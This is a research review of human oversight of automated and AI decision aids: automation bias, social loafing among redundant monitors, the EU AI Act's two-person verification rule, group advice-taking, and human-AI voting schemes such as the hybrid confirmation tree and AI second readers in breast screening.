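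Skitka gives no separate averages for pairs and solo students, but the reported spread allows a rough estimate of how large a difference the experiment could have missed. If both members of a pair had watched as closely as a person working alone, and had overlooked events independently of each other, the pair would have made about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. An experiment of this size would detect a difference that large more than nine times out of ten, but it could easily have missed a reduction of half an error.

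Training did reduce commission errors. Students who were told only that they could verify the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify every directive followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer. A third group, who were also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen had no effect, and nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors. The published version of the study, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same conclusions about crews and training.

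The evidence on professional pilots is weaker. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier and colleagues as finding no obvious benefit from teams. But Skitka notes that the NASA simulation run alongside the student experiment had only two-person crews. Without comparable pilots flying alone, it could show that crews make these errors but not whether the second pilot prevented any.

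Another of Skitka's experiments suggests why people follow wrong directives. Seventy students read about an aircraft emergency in which the computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine was failing. They chose between the two 18 times, each time knowing how reliable both sources were. Most chose the more reliable source, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that students in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges before acting, since people who saw both sources did not dismiss the gauges. These were choices on paper, with no workload or time pressure. If that explanation is right, a second person can prevent commission errors only by looking at the gauges.

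### How much a second check could help

Suppose one person checking an automated system misses 30% of its mistakes. If two people check independently and either can step in, a mistake gets through only when both miss it, or 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If having a partner makes each of them relax and miss 50%, the pair misses 25%, which is barely better than one person checking alone. If each misses more than about 55% (the square root of 0.3), the pair does worse than one person alone.

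The 9% figure also holds only if the two people's misses are unrelated, and some mistakes are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the system's mistakes are easy and half are hard, and each checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each checker still misses 30% overall. But even if the two never communicate, the pair now misses 1% of the easy mistakes and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% in total.

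More generally, if each person misses a share *m* of the mistakes and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

| Each person misses | Correlation between misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 37.5% |

In the fifth row, moderate relaxation and a weak correlation together cancel the whole benefit of the second person, though neither would do so alone.

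### Checking less because someone else is checking

People can put less effort into a task they share than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. This was known long before anyone studied it with automation. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. One explanation is that people work hard only to the extent that they expect their own effort to matter. When one diligent person could do all the checking, a second person's effort may seem to add little.

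Skitka's crew experiment measured errors but not how often people looked at the gauges, so it cannot show whether loafing was the cause. Researchers in Berlin later measured checking directly. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where an automated system reported the state of each reaction chamber and proposed an action. To verify a report, they had to click to open two sets of raw data, and the software logged every click. In the first experiment, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007, people who believed they had a partner checked less than people working alone and were at greater risk of omission errors.

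In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found the same with 46 participants. People who thought a crewmate was also monitoring the system checked it significantly less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller among those who expected the researchers to track their individual monitoring and tell them the results afterwards.

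The 2016 experiment tested whether a pair could still do better than one person even if both members loafed. Eighteen people worked alone and 18 worked in nine pairs. Partners could not see each other's workstations and were not allowed to talk, and they knew that only their joint performance would count. There were 144 reports to check.

| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
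| Person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Pair, counting a check by either member | 125 | 87% |

The difference between pairs and people working alone was not significant (*p* = 0.18). Cymek, Jahn and Manzey conclude that loafing can largely cancel the gain from a second person. But nine pairs were too few to rule out a useful gain, and the pairs left fewer reports unchecked (19, compared with 32).

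The rest of the expected gain was lost because each partner checked fewer reports than people working alone did. By these figures, two partners checking independently, and as often as people working alone, would have covered about 137 reports. At the partners' actual, lower rate, independent checking would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the real pairs did, so the partners weren't skipping the same reports more often than chance would predict.

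The pairs' advantage also came mostly from the first two of the experiment's 12 blocks. After that, people working alone checked more and more, while people with partners checked slightly less. The session lasted 48 minutes, so the results might be worse over a longer shift. The automated system never failed during the experiment, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many mistakes they would have caught.

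*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which an automated system sometimes failed. People who had a partner and expected only the team to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined performance as a team was no better than one person's. When people with partners instead expected individual feedback, they checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and teams then outperformed individuals.

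If partners' misses were independent, a 25% drop would cancel the gain from adding a second person only if someone working alone found at least 89% of the failures. At lower rates, the partners must have missed some of the same failures, or the teams had a real advantage that was too small for the experiments to detect.

Loafing also seems to depend more on how people work together than on whether they have a partner. In the Berlin experiments, each person's checks were counted only as part of a shared total, and partners could not discuss what they saw. Natali's puzzle groups sat together and had to agree on each answer, and they were less likely than individuals to abandon right answers for the chatbot's wrong ones. Group members may have found it harder to hide that they had not tried a puzzle, although nobody measured effort in that experiment.

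### Checking what a partner has already checked

In many reviews, an AI system or a colleague examines something first, and a second reviewer then sees the result. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in sequence. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

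The 2023 experiment replaced the first checker with a robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which the robot seemed to have marked the defects. The researchers had faked the robot's inspection and prepared the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter.

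People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of each board and spent about the same time on it. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If that is right, a supervisor who monitors only review times or mouse movements would not notice the problem.

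This result needs replication. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. People also signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if people left its correct marks in place, the robot and the person together still found about 94, or 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. A second check can therefore be worth having even when the second checker is less attentive, as long as the first is good. The second checker's inattention does harm only when the first checker makes one of its few mistakes, which are what the second checker is there to catch.

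### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require a second person for one kind of AI, remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. One example is a system that compares a face from security camera footage with a collection of photographs. According to the European Commission, a system at a stadium entrance does not count if people have to step in front of it to get in.

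Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so how widely the rule applies will depend heavily on those laws.

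The rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July 2026 delayed it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new date for this category of high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

None of the experiments above involved identifying faces, but they bear on how the rule might work. It is aimed at commission errors, since the two people review only the matches that the system proposes and have no chance to notice someone it failed to recognise. Suppose 100 of the proposed matches are wrong. One verifier who misses 30% of them lets 30 through, while two equally careful verifiers working independently both miss nine. If each becomes less careful and misses 50%, the number rises to 25. A weak correlation between their misses, perhaps because some wrong matches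 look very convincing, raises it to 30, the same as with one careful verifier.

Requiring both people to confirm also blocks more correct matches. If each verifier wrongly refuses 5% of the 900 correct matches, a single verifier blocks 45 and two independent verifiers block about 88. That increase may be acceptable, because the reason given for the rule in Recital 73 of the Act's preamble is the serious harm that an incorrect match can do to the person concerned.

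Requiring verifiers to work separately should help keep one from adopting the other's opinion. It does not prevent loafing, because the partners in the 2016 experiment also worked separately and still checked less. A duty to verify is not enough to make people check carefully either, judging by the students who were told they must verify every directive and still followed more than half of the wrong ones. The training requirement has better support, provided the training covers automation bias itself. Article 14 also requires that people overseeing any high-risk system be able to remain aware of this bias.

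Much will depend on how organisations carry out the checks. *Recital 73* allows the system's operator to be one of the two verifiers, and suggests that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Those logs could show who confirmed each match, but not whether either person looked closely. The Berlin experiments suggest that an organisation could make better use of the logs by occasionally inserting matches it knows to be wrong and telling each verifier how many they caught.

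## Do groups take less outside advice than individuals in general?

Pairs usually give less weight to outside advice than individuals do, at least when the advice comes from other people and arrives after the pair has agreed on an answer. In the 2023 experiment, however, groups gave the AI's answer more often than individuals did (73% of cases versus 60%). The timing of the advice is the most likely reason for the difference, although the evidence for this comes mainly from studies of human advice.

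### How psychologists measure the effect of advice

Most research on advice uses a set-up called the judge-adviser system. The judge estimates a number, such as the percentage of households that own a pet, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. Researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moved as a share of the distance to the adviser's number:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

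Suppose a judge first says 40%, sees an adviser's estimate of 60%, and settles on 45%. The judge has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the adviser, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A judge who ignored the advice would score 0, one who averaged the two estimates would score 0.5, and one who adopted the adviser's estimate would score 1.

Averaging is a sensible rule when the judge and adviser are equally skilled, because their errors may partly cancel out. If the true figure is 52%, the judge's first estimate of 40% was 12 points too low and the adviser's 60% was 8 points too high, but their average of 50% is off by only two points. When both err in the same direction, the error of the average is halfway between theirs. In most experiments, judges move less than halfway toward the advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

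The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or that 30% of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it.

### The cost of collaboration

The psychologists Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller used this set-up to compare individuals with pairs. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 252 people estimated nine quantities related to US geography, demographics and commerce, either alone or in pairs after a discussion. They then saw estimates from other individuals or pairs and could revise their own. In each of the two rounds, participants started with a $30 bonus and lost a dollar for every percentage point of error.

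Pairs gave the advice an average weight of 19.5%, compared with 32.3% for individuals. Members of pairs were also more confident in their first estimates, and *The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson, 2012) attributes the difference in weight to this confidence. Pairs were no better than individuals at judging whether their own estimate or the adviser's was more accurate.

The pairs' first estimates were slightly more accurate than the individuals', but this advantage had disappeared by the final round. Minson calculated from the pairs' estimates that they would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did. The experiment did not test this directly, since no pairs were made to give the advice more weight.

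### Should a pair give advice less weight?

In 2013, the psychologists Thomas Schultze, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt argued that the pairs had good reason to give the advice less weight. An individual who hears from one adviser has two opinions to combine, so each deserves half the weight. A pair's estimate already contains two opinions, so the adviser's is one of three and deserves only a third. They compared these ideal weights with the weights people had actually given:

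| Judge | Adviser | Ideal weight | Observed weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 50.0% | 31.6% | 18.4 points |
| Individual | Pair | 66.7% | 33.2% | 33.5 points |
| Pair | Individual | 33.3% | 19.1% | 14.2 points |
| Pair | Pair | 50.0% | 19.9% | 30.1 points |

Pairs and individuals both gave advice too little weight by this standard, and the shortfall did not differ significantly between them (*p* = 0.40). Schultze and his colleagues concluded that the two discounted advice equally. They also noticed that judges gave a pair's advice hardly any more weight than one person's, even though it combined two people's opinions.

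The claim that pairs and individuals discount advice equally is less secure than it looks. The reported test is compatible with pairs having an average shortfall from about 13 points smaller than individuals' to about five points larger. The result also depends on measuring the shortfall as the difference between the ideal and actual weights, rather than as a ratio. Pairs gave an individual's advice 57% of its ideal weight, while individuals gave it 63%. For a pair's advice, the figures were 40% and 50%. By this measure, pairs look somewhat more resistant to advice.

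Minson and Mueller replied that a pair's estimate does not really contain two independent opinions. Their participants started talking without first writing down private estimates, as people often do outside the laboratory. If one person suggests 40% first, the other may adjust towards that number, so the joint estimate may contain little more information than one person's.

Their data supported this. The pairs' first estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, while the averaged estimates of two people who had worked separately were off by only 34.4. Minson and Mueller also calculated how much weight judges would have needed to give the advice to reach the correct answers. For pairs advised by an individual, this was 52.9%, which is not significantly different from half and far above the proposed third.

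A simple model, not taken from either side, shows what they disagreed about. Suppose the pair's estimate is the average of two equally good opinions whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The adviser is just as good and makes errors unrelated to theirs. The weight on advice that minimises the expected squared error is then:

ideal weight = (1 + *ρ*) / (3 + *ρ*)

If the two opinions are independent (*ρ* = 0), the ideal weight on outside advice is a third, as Schultze and his colleagues assumed. If the second person just repeats the first (*ρ* = 1), the ideal weight is a half, close to Minson and Mueller's figure. A correlation of 0.5 gives 43%. The right weight depends on how much independent information the second person still contributes after the two have talked.

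### The 2019 experiments

Schultze's team returned to the question in 2019 in three experiments with 799 students. The first repeated the 2012 design, using the nine original questions in German and six new ones whose answers had no upper limit, such as the population of Hamburg. In the second and third experiments, half of the pairs wrote down private estimates before they talked, so that each joint estimate would start from two independent opinions. The other pairs talked immediately, as in 2012.

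The average weights of advice were:

| | Individuals | Pairs who talked immediately | Pairs who first estimated privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.36 | 0.23 | not included |
| Second experiment | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Third experiment | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Both kinds of pair gave advice significantly less weight than individuals did, which supports the 2012 finding. The two kinds of pair did not differ reliably from each other.

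The lower weight pairs gave to advice was partly justified. Across the three experiments, individuals' first estimates on the nine original questions were off by an average of 16.2 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for pairs who talked immediately and 14.2 for pairs who first estimated privately. Talking immediately thus gave pairs a little under half of the improvement they could have had by writing down their own estimates first. Pairs who talked immediately should have given advice somewhat less weight than individuals did and more weight than the other pairs did, but the two kinds of pair gave it almost the same weight.

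Pairs also gave advice little weight when discussion had not improved their accuracy. In the first experiment, pairs and individuals were equally accurate on the original questions, but pairs gave advice a weight of 0.22 and individuals 0.34. On three of the new questions, people were about as likely to guess too high as too low, so two people's errors often cancelled out. Pairs were much more accurate on these, with a typical error of 32% compared with 56% for individuals, but the weights were similar to those on the original questions, at 0.23 for pairs and 0.40 for individuals.

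Schultze and his colleagues think pairs follow a general belief that two heads are better than one and fail to notice when this is untrue. Shared biases and the pull of the first number mentioned are hard for people to detect in themselves. On this view, pairs are just as reluctant to take advice as individuals are, but they also count their joint estimate as two full opinions.

The numbers fit this account closely. If an individual gives an adviser's opinion a certain weight, a pair that counts itself as two people should give it two thirds as much. Over all three experiments, the average for 303 pairs differed from this prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers extended the rule to a group of *N* people:

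group's weight of advice = individual's weight of advice × 2 / (*N* + 1)

A group of three would therefore give advice half the weight that an individual does, but these experiments included no groups of that size, so the prediction is untested. The rule closely fits the average results, but that does not show that any particular pair reasoned this way.

Confidence explained less of the difference between pairs and individuals than Minson and Mueller had thought. Pairs rated their confidence 0.29 points higher than individuals did on a five-point scale, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the difference in how much weight they gave advice. When the three experiments were taken separately, the link was too weak to detect in two of them.

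The pairs' greater confidence in the 2019 experiments is still relevant to the 2023 result, in which groups who rejected a wrong recommendation were 0.28 points more confident than individuals who did. That difference could partly reflect which cases the groups chose to reject. Such selection cannot explain the 2019 result, because people rated every question before they saw any advice.

### How far the 2023 groups departed from this pattern

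Without first answers, nobody can calculate a true weight of advice for the 2023 experiment. A rough equivalent is possible using the pilot study, in which people who never saw the COMPAS recommendation matched it on 42.3% of cases. Suppose individuals in the main experiment would have done the same without the recommendation, and that it never led anyone to move away from it. To reach 60% reliance, they must have switched to the AI's answer in about 31% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed:

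(0.60 − 0.423) / (1 − 0.423) = 0.31

This is about the same weight that individuals in the 2012 and 2019 experiments gave to another person's estimate. If the groups had discounted the AI as the rule above predicts for pairs and trios, their reliance would have been about 53%, but it was 73%. The calculation assumes that groups without AI would have matched COMPAS as often as individuals did, which nobody tested, but the 20-point gap is large enough to need an explanation.

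The experiments differed in at least five ways:

| | Human advice, 2012 and 2019 | COMPAS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When advice appeared | After a joint estimate | Before discussion |
| Form of the answer | A number | Yes or no |
| Adviser | Another participant or pair | An algorithm |
| Experience of the adviser | None | Eight practice cases with feedback |
| Size of groups | Two | Two or three |

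A difference can explain the reversal only if it affects groups more than individuals. An adviser whom everybody trusts more would raise reliance in both conditions without necessarily changing which was higher. The need for a joint answer can't explain the reversal by itself, because the pairs advised by other people also had to agree on their final estimates.

### Advice before or after agreement

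Pairs in the earlier experiments saw advice after they had agreed on a number, so changing it meant reopening a joint decision. In the 2023 experiment, the AI's answer was on the screen before anyone had spoken, when the group still had to agree on an answer.

The possibility that the timing of advice matters came up before the first study was published. In a 2011 online discussion of Minson and Mueller's *The cost of collaboration*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested giving pairs the advice before they talked. If the members disagreed, he argued, the advice might support one member's view and help the pair decide who was closer to the truth. It could then have more influence than advice given after a decision, because one member would already agree with it. Minson agreed that the result would be different and expected it to resemble anchoring. Chiang and colleagues later saw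 similar tiebreaking in their chat logs.

Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020), in *Advice taking by groups*, tested this idea with human advice. Individuals and pairs answered 15 general-knowledge questions whose answers were percentages. The researchers required half of the pairs to reach consensus before receiving advice and prevented the other half from doing so. They predicted that pairs who had reached consensus would discount advice more than individuals would, and that pairs who had not would discount it less than individuals if their members began with rather different opinions.

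The second prediction describes what seems to have happened in the 2023 groups. Larson and colleagues found support for most of their five hypotheses, which is encouraging but does not alone establish this one. They suggest that seeking consensus makes people want to treat the question as closed, so they don't welcome later advice.

Yaniv (2012) suggests that individuals, too, combine others' opinions differently when they have no view of their own. This could make both individuals and groups more receptive to a recommendation shown at the start, but only groups could also use it to settle a disagreement between members.

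A group that commits to an answer first may still take outside advice. The quiz teams committed first, and they nearly always adopted an AI answer when they were unsure of their own.

### Numbers and yes/no answers

A pair making a numerical estimate can move a little towards the advice, but a pair answering a yes/no question must either keep their answer or change it completely. Advice is also much more likely to match what people already think when there are only two options. In a preliminary test for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of the ten students changed an answer when the advice agreed with it, so the researchers showed advice only when it disagreed. The 2023 measure of reliance counts cases where the advice agrees as well as cases where it disagrees.

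The form of the answer could even hide the fact that a group was discounting advice. Suppose one member of a pair thinks a defendant has a 15% chance of being arrested again and the other thinks the chance is 75%. The AI predicts an arrest, which both treat as an estimate of 100%. An individual gives this advice a weight of 0.3, and a pair gives it only 0.2:

- first member alone: 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 100% = 40.5%, so the answer is "no"
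- second member alone: 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 100% = 82.5%, so the answer is "yes"
- the pair, starting from their average of 45%: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 100% = 56%, so the answer is "yes"

Working alone, the two people follow the AI half the time. Together they follow it even though they give it less weight, because their disagreement puts them close to 50% and a small shift toward its advice is enough. The result would be the opposite if their starting opinions were 5% and 65%, because the pair would end at 48% and answer "no" while the second member alone would still answer "yes". A yes/no choice can produce higher reliance in groups, but only for certain patterns of disagreement.

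This also means the two literatures may conflict less than their headline results suggest. A group could give an AI recommendation less weight than an individual would and still match the AI's answer more often. The 2023 data cannot show whether this happened, because participants never estimated probabilities.

### Whether the adviser is an algorithm

People working alone sometimes give more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found this in experiments where members of the public estimated quantities in a picture or forecast the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

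Other studies find no such preference, or the reverse. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), individuals making forecasts gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from both a personal AI and a human expert. The uncertainty range for the company's AI was 0.42 to 0.79, which includes 0.55, so the difference may not be real.

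Schultze and Darrah point out in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* that people's aversion to algorithms depends on having been able to see them perform. Participants in the 2023 experiment had seen COMPAS make mistakes, but individuals and group members had the same practice, so that experience cannot easily explain why groups relied on it more.

Individuals and pairs should both give more weight to a more accurate adviser, but pairs should still give it less than individuals do. If an algorithm's expected squared error were a quarter of a person's, its ideal weight would be 80% for an individual and 67% for a pair with two independent opinions. COMPAS did not have this advantage in the practice cases.

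An algorithm could still have a special role in groups if members see it as neutral, as Ulqinaku and colleagues suggested for consumers who choose jointly. In *Better Together?*, researchers watched child protection teams' discussions and thought that members' encouragement of one another helped keep the algorithm in use. However, they could not compare teams with individuals, and they detected no gain in efficiency from larger teams.

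### How sure people were beforehand

The reported ratings give no sign that low confidence made the 2023 participants unusually open to advice, even though the COMPAS cases were hard and people who know little about a question have more reason to take it. Chiang and colleagues report that pilot participants' confidence averaged 3.61 out of 5, while individuals in the 2019 experiments averaged about 2.5 on their five-point scale. The two scales measured different things, though, because the 2019 students rated their confidence that an estimate was within a certain distance of the truth.

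Whether unsure members lean towards different answers may matter more. Two members who both lean weakly towards "no" can agree without help, but if one leans towards "yes", they need some way to choose.

No published experiment on groups advised by an algorithm appears to have varied the type of adviser, the form of the answer or members' initial confidence. Chiang and colleagues say future work should test whether their results hold when people do not see the AI recommendation upfront. Timing is the best-supported explanation for now because it is the only one researchers have tested directly in groups, though mostly with advice from people.

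## Is it better to collect separate votes than to discuss?

It depends on the task. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people with an AI recommendation either to vote separately or to discuss. In studies without AI, Minson and Mueller found that averaging two separate estimates worked better than letting pairs talk first, but Natali found that groups solving puzzles did better after a minute of discussion than their members' combined private answers. People can show each other why a puzzle answer is right, which is harder to do with an estimate.

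Most of the evidence on separate votes that include an AI does not compare them with discussion. These votes have usually been more accurate than one person with AI advice, but often less accurate than the AI alone.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a simple rule for combining two people and an AI:

1. One person and the AI answer separately, without seeing each other's answers.
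2. If the answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

On a yes/no question, this is a majority vote in which the third voter takes part only if the first two disagree. Some of the 2023 groups did the reverse, using the AI to settle disagreements between people.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases. They disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, and the second person gets 70% of those right:

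accuracy = 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 82.6%

This takes an average of 1.38 human judgements per case. A majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only to break ties, would be right 78.4% of the time and need an average of 2.42 judgements.

The tree's final answer differs from the AI's only when both people independently reject the AI's answer. In this example, both reject 49% of the AI's wrong answers (0.7²) and 9% of its correct ones (0.3²). Over-reliance is therefore 51%, under-reliance is 9% and discrimination is 40 percentage points, compared with 8 points in the 2023 groups. The people in the example also know much more about their task than the 2023 participants did.

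Whether the tree improves on the AI alone depends on how accurate two people are when they agree. If each is right with probability *h*, the tree does better than the AI only when the AI's accuracy is below:

*h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

For people who are right 70% of the time, this limit is about 84.5%. With a 90% accurate AI, the tree would be right only 86.8% of the time, because the two people would overturn more correct AI answers than wrong ones.

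### What happens when errors overlap

Real errors are rarely independent, since some cases mislead almost everyone. Berger and colleagues measure the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict from their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. In their model, the AI and the second person each sometimes copy the first person's answer and otherwise judge independently. Applying it to the example above, with the same kappa between the two people as between the first person and the AI, gives:

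| Kappa | Tree | Three people, majority vote | AI alone | Human judgements per case in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6% | 78.4% | 80% | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 80.7% | 76.8% | 80% | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 77.2% | 74.1% | 80% | 1.27 |

At a kappa of 0.3, the second person is called in less often and is right in only about 58% of those cases. Overlap between the two people lowers the tree's accuracy more than overlap between the first person and the AI does. Accuracy falls to 78.8% when only the two people overlap at a kappa of 0.3, and to 80.3% when only the first person and the AI do.

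Berger and colleagues then applied the tree to six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and rearrest. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but less accurate than the AI alone. It used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote. The gain over the majority vote was smallest on rearrest, where the researchers used Dressel and Farid's Broward County cases and a simple statistical model in place of COMPAS.

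The tree would probably have performed even worse on the harder cases in the 2023 experiment. If two people judged separately, as accurately as the pilot participants did, and then voted with COMPAS, they would be right on only about 51% of cases, compared with 57.8% for the groups that discussed.

### Comparison with ordinary AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Its ten datasets contain about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing judgements that people had already made without AI, adding the AI's answer and working out the decision the rule would have produced.

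The tree was ahead in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 percentage points (judging whether beer reviews were positive) and 6.6 points (spotting fake hotel reviews). In four datasets, the 95% uncertainty interval for the lead included zero. The pooled lead was 4.45 points, but more than half of the cases came from one rearrest dataset with a large lead. A simple average across the datasets is about 3.4 points.

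The tree's advantage comes from how it resolves disagreements. In every 100 cases, the first person was wrong and the AI right in about 21, and the person was right and the AI wrong in about 13.

| Who decides after a disagreement | Right answers when the AI was right (21 cases) | Right answers when the AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total right out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | about 17.5 |
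| A second person, judging separately | 71% | 47% | about 21 |

People who saw advice tended to keep their own answer whether or not the AI was right. A second person had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often, including when it was wrong. At these rates, the tree does better than showing people advice if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements, and the AI was right in about 62%.

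The researchers conclude that people follow advice too rarely and distinguish poorly between good and bad advice. They use two measures from signal detection theory, namely how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice and how readily they accept advice in general. A model built on these measures correctly predicted which method would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

The tree mostly corrected the first problem, by following the AI more often, and did little about the second. When advised people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, a difference of 14 points. Second people in the tree sided with the AI in 71% and 53% of such disagreements, a difference of 18 points. In five of the original studies, people had judged the same cases without AI before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant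 to switch. The results could differ where people see the AI's answer first and over-rely on it.

Explanations sometimes changed the result. Across 16 further conditions in which people saw an explanation of the AI's judgement, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three losses were on the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time but people without AI were right only 51% of the time, which is close to guessing and made them poor tiebreakers. The tree's record on these reviews is weaker than it looks, because three of its wins there were against people who saw an explanation but not the AI's answer. In the four conditions that did show the answer, the tree lost three times and roughly tied once.

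The tree's accuracy depends on who breaks the tie. Compared with giving the first person AI advice, the tree raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points when the second person was among the most accurate third of participants, and lowered it by one to three points when the second person was among the least accurate third. An organisation with one senior specialist could therefore reserve that person for the disagreements, which made up 20% to 49% of cases.

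### Separate readings in radiology

Radiologists used this kind of procedure before anyone added AI to it. In double reading, two radiologists examine the same images independently, and a third may settle disagreements. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021), in *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, simulated a version with an AI as the second reader. Twelve radiologists had each judged 427 knee scans as normal or abnormal. The researchers left out the most accurate radiologist and the least accurate one, then combined the answers of the other ten with those of an AI that was right 81.7% of the time. A second radiologist's answer counted only if the first radiologist and the AI disagreed.

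| | Accuracy | Abnormal knees identified | Normal knees cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger AI alone | 84.5% | 94.8% | 76.3% |
| Majority vote with the weaker AI | 87.7% | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Abnormal if the radiologist or the weaker AI says so | 81.3% | 95.2% | 70.0% |

The vote was considerably more accurate than the individual radiologists, who averaged 80.8%. But it missed 17% of abnormal knees, while the stronger AI missed about 5%. A hospital that worries most about missed injuries might prefer the third rule despite its lower accuracy. If the voters' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91% of the time, so their errors overlapped somewhat here too.

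In a more recent study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), people actually settled the disagreements. The study used past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second human reader with an AI. Pairs of readers then discussed the disputed cases and reached a consensus. At one of the two screening centres, they also reviewed cases that both first readers had wanted to recall for more tests.

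The final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. The AI version recalled 49.2% of women with cancer, compared with 48.0%, and cleared 96.8% of women without it, compared with 96.5%. The percentages for women with cancer are low because they include cancers that doctors found only during 39 months of follow-up. Using the AI increased the number of disputed or reviewed cases by 53%, but Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40%.

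The pairs removed many false alarms, but they also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. In 80 of these, routine screening had missed the cancer and doctors found it later. The pairs sometimes had good reason to doubt the AI, which had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's location. A live tiebreak can therefore lose correct AI answers that a simulated vote might have kept.

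*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, in which the AI's opinion could prompt another review but could not cancel a recall. Two people read each of 10,889 women's mammograms without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recall and the AI disagreed, human readers reviewed the case again. They reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. In four of those 11 cases, human arbitration had already ended without a recall.

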